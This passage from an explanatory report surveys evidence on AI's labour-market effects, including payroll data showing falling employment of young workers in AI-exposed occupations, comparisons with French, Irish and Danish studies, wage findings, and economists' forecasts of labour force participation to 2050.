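The researchers attribute the judge's errors mainly to its poor command of professional software, and AI is getting better at using such software. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on a test of using a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Even an imperfect AI critic can be useful. The Center for AI Safety had one send work back for revision before any person saw it, which improved the final results.

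Better computer skills should remove the errors that come from not opening the right file. They won't necessarily remove blind spots that the worker and the judge share, so people may have to keep checking samples of the work after they stop checking every piece.

People who check AI's work can also help to train AI to replace them, as other workers do in Farboodi and colleagues' model. When experts turn their judgement into written corrections, they produce data that a later model can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

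## What employment data show and what economists expect

AI can now do a good deal of skilled work, but few experienced workers seem to have lost their jobs to it so far. The clearest change in the employment data is among people just starting out.

### Young workers in US payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked millions of workers monthly using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. In the November 2025 version, they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, relative to the least exposed. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

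The 16% comes from comparing workers within the same firm, so that a firm's general hiring freeze doesn't look like an effect of AI. The August 2026 version, with records up to June 2026, leads with a simpler calculation. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, with 89 jobs for every 100 at the start instead of 110.

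The 16% and 19% figures for the gap come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the gap has grown. By the newer measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. The within-firm results are still in the same direction, but their precision varies, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved their data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in those two fifths in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% therefore lowers total employment by about 0.6% at most, which would be hard to see in national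 statistics.

The decline in young workers' employment came from less hiring, not more dismissals. The rate at which people left or lost their jobs has fallen since 2022, and among young workers it fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

### Why the researchers separate two uses of AI

Exposure scores don't distinguish between replacing a worker and helping one, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic classes a request as automating if Claude does the task in the worker's place, and as augmenting if Claude helps the worker do it.

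Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate work, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it for help (augmenting use). In a calculation that included both kinds of use and total use, an occupation one standard deviation higher in automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for people aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and almost no different for workers over 40. One standard deviation more augmenting use was associated with growth about 2 points higher for people aged 41 to 49.

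The researchers consider this their most direct evidence about how AI affects jobs. It fits the idea that AI complements experience and replaces what beginners know. But the classification describes only what AI does for the person using it, not how that use affects colleagues. A law partner who drafts a memo with Claude's help counts as an augmented worker, even if a junior lawyer used to write such memos. So some augmenting uses may also reduce hiring.

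### Interest rates, remote work and education

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and more expensive borrowing can discourage hiring. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. The pandemic also disrupted the education of people who have since graduated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect.

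| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Amount of remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The researchers admit that their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Their results hold up when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, where a hiring slump after the pandemic boom would have been most likely.

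Education is harder to control for, because exposed jobs and graduate jobs are largely the same jobs. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, no more than 35% of workers in any occupation are graduates. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. But 9 points is better if graduates' prospects have worsened for other reasons. The data are not enough to tell which is right, so the range of 9 to 18 points is more informative than the headline figure.

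The pandemic raises another doubt, because jobs exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020 and some later decline was likely even without AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned the gap to its 2018 and 2019 level by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

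If the decline had only reversed the pandemic boom, it would have stopped in 2022. The boom is therefore a poor explanation for the whole decline, but this doesn't show that AI caused the rest. Other research has found that conditions in AI-exposed jobs were worsening before ChatGPT was released.

### Does the pattern appear in national data?

ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm, and the main sample includes only firms that were in the data for the whole study period. If young people found work at new businesses instead, the sample would not include those jobs.

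Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew about 2 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in ADP's records over the same period was 13 points.

In professional, information and financial services, though, the two sources show similar gaps, 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. They differ most in education, health and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in those industries grew 25 points faster in exposed jobs, while in ADP's records it grew 7 points slower. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain some of this difference. The decline in exposed office industries therefore looks real, but 19% is probably too high for the whole economy.

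Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used another government survey and different comparison groups. They tested whether unemployment among recent graduates rose in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, and found no significant increase in either comparison. This was still true when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the recent graduates' unemployment rate. They did find some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations suited to remote work.

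These results can be reconciled, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial earnings fell by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Their initial employment also fell, by five percentage points, so the change of industry doesn't explain the whole loss.

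The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studied the whole labour market and found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Its analysis, dated 14 October 2026, also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI. One would expect the same results if AI affected only a small group of young workers, so they count against large general job losses but not against the Stanford team's findings.

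### France, Ireland and Denmark

In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Since the end of 2022, French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

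French newspapers made this sound more drastic. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* ("Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI", 2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Both figures measure hiring, which can fall without lowering employment if departures fall by the same number. The study found no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

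In an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, described by Genre and Parpais for the Banque de France, firms expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years and to moderately reduce employment. They did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If they are right, prices would fall too little to preserve many jobs by attracting more customers.

The Irish government has also found that firms are adjusting mainly through hiring, according to Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. But AI is not the only possible cause of a pattern that several countries share, because they also went through the same pandemic and the rise in interest rates that followed.

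Denmark offers a more direct test because researchers there can see which employers have adopted AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found a decline in early-career employment much like the American one. The decline was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own firm used generative AI.

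This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the drop in junior hiring. If a law firm stops recruiting because AI drafts its documents, a similar firm that doesn't use AI should keep recruiting. AI could still be the cause, though. The firm without AI may hold back because it expects to adopt AI soon, or because it is losing clients to the firm that already has. Firms that adopt AI may also be growing for other reasons, which would hide any jobs AI replaces.

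ADP's records don't identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't repeat the Danish test and compared American states instead. In the states where people use Claude most, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. States differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of firms.

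### What has happened to pay

If AI is replacing workers, it could reduce their pay instead of their numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between exposed and other jobs, at any age. When a firm stops hiring beginners, its average salary can rise even if nobody gets a raise, so the researchers also looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits.

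Among workers who stayed, inflation-adjusted pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs than elsewhere, but among older recruits, starting pay rose faster in exposed jobs. Both differences were small. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs such as software engineering, and salaries may be slow to change. Autor and Thompson's work suggests that AI may also be raising pay in jobs where it removes routine tasks and lowering it where it removes expert ones, with little effect on the average.

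*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 using records of what people do with Claude. After 2023, heavily exposed occupations showed a 6.7% "decline in real wage growth" and no detectable change in employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners were not significantly affected.

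The study's wording leaves unclear whether pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been or grows 6.7% more slowly. The first reading is probably right, because the study estimates that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a salary of roughly $72,000. The loss for service workers is so large that something other than AI probably contributed to it. If the pattern is right, it offers little support for the view that AI has already lowered the pay of highly skilled workers.

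In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since language models appeared, people in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption have become less likely to find work or change employers, relative to others. They have also become more likely to change what they do within the same job. AI used to go with faster wage growth, but this link has weakened markedly.

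Workers who change tasks without changing employers largely fit the complementarity argument, since they move to the ones AI doesn't do. But in models where displaced workers share in the gains from automation, they often have to change occupation to do so, which is harder in a labour market where few people move.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Karger and colleagues asked several groups to forecast the US economy, in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. About 400 members of the public also took part.

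The forecasters considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and surpasses every freelance programmer and paralegal. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

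The main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in early 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
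| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation would fall even if AI had little effect, because the population is ageing. Economists expect a rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million "lost jobs".

That number became the headline of HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The original figure is for 2050 and assumes rapid AI progress, which economists considered unlikely. HRD's own chart gives a participation rate of 57.0% for the moderate scenario, which implies about six million fewer people in the labour force than with slow progress. The economists forecast a smaller labour force, not 10 million layoffs. Participation also falls when people retire early or choose to live on other income,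 and the unemployed still count as participants.

The median forecast is very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress, they found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would drop below 45%.

Economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. The models in earlier sections differ in a similar way, since they start from the same technology but predict very different wages. Faster progress in AI therefore won't automatically bring economists to agree.

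Economists' forecast for skilled office workers looks particularly optimistic. These workers made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025, and economists expect a similar share in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, a scenario defined to include AI that surpasses paralegals and freelance programmers. Superforecasters expect the share to fall to 16%. Economists expect most of the growth to be in care and other service work, which would rise from about 46% of the labour force to 57%.

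Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for this, with little effect on the results. The survey also ended before most of AI's 2026 improvement on freelance projects, so the same people might now consider rapid progress more likely.

### When fewer jobs might be good news

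A smaller survey, in which the Wall Street Journal asked Chandar and 15 other economists about AI, seems more pessimistic at first. Chandar reports 15 answers on jobs. Five economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, predicted a net loss, eight predicted no change and two predicted net growth. All the respondents expected AI to raise productivity.

Chandar also predicted a loss, because he expects AI to make many people rich enough over the next 50 years or so that they choose to work less, not because he thinks they will be unable to find work. Higher pay makes an extra hour of work more rewarding, but it also lets people afford more free time. Income from investments or government payments has only the second effect, which may be why European aristocrats of the eighteenth century chose leisure over jobs.

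Past economic growth has mostly shortened the working day instead of reducing the number of workers. People in Western countries worked about 40% more hours in the mid-nineteenth century than they do now, and labor force participation among Americans of prime working age has been roughly flat for 25 years. Chandar thinks this pattern could change if households no longer need wages to live well.

A lawyer who retires at 50 on income from AI shares and one who gives up looking for work at 50 both reduce the number of people in jobs, so the three answers don't reliably indicate optimism or pessimism. Chandar suspects that those who answered "no change" meant a small or very uncertain change. Fifteen economists are also too few to show what the profession thinks.

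Economists disagree about how AI will affect their own jobs. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, who once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis for which the council had roughly 35 staff. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, says that AI tools he built in two federal offices increased demand for economists. Furman was describing what AI can do, not recommending cuts. Both could be right if officials ask for more analysis when it becomes cheaper.

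### What today's data can test

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms still make modest use of AI. But existing data can be used to test short-run predictions. In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. If young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups keeps falling at its average pace since 2022, it will be about 22% below its November 2022 level by May 2030. These groups don't match entry-level office jobs exactly, but the decline would have to speed up a lot for Amodei to be right.

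Long-run predictions are harder to test because stable employment among experienced workers is consistent with two very different futures. People may permanently keep some essential tasks, and their work may stay valuable. Or wages may rise with automation at first and later collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Several observations would help distinguish the two futures.

| What to observe in heavily automated occupations | If human work remains scarce | If machines are close to replacing it |
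|---|---|---|
| Pay of experienced workers | Keeps rising as AI takes over more tasks | Stops rising, then falls while output still grows |
| Extra price that clients pay for an expert's involvement | Holds steady or rises | Shrinks, perhaps before pay does |
| Dismissals of experienced workers | Stay low while demand is growing | Rise even while demand is growing |

Pay is the most useful of these, but only alongside data on output and on who does the work. Radiologists' pay could fall because patients wanted no more scans, or because AI let less specialised doctors do the same work, in which case radiologists would have lost their advantage to other people. Evidence of the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model would be falling pay for experienced people whose skills were still rare, in an occupation where output was growing and AI was doing more of the work. The small and conflicting differences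 in base salaries so far don't show this.

The extra price for an expert's work could give an earlier warning. The most a firm would pay for an expert can fall while output is still rising, as with the lawyer whose last task was negotiating. Salary surveys might not show this for years if employment contracts keep pay steady. Comparing the price of a contract checked by a lawyer with the price of one checked only by AI could reveal it much sooner.

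A spread of the employment decline to older workers would not by itself show that AI has become better at replacing experience. Beginners whom firms didn't hire will be missing from each older age group in turn, even if AI never improves in that way. Someone who was 25 in November 2022 was 28 or 29 by June 2026, and the ADP records already show a decline among people aged 26 to 30, though a much smaller one than among younger workers. Data on dismissals avoid this problem because they cover only people who were hired.

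These observations are better at ruling out lasting complementarity than at confirming it. If the pay of experienced workers fell across many automated occupations while output grew, and they couldn't find equally well-paid work elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that AI still made their skills more valuable. But if their pay kept rising, it could still collapse later, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise for a long time before they collapse.
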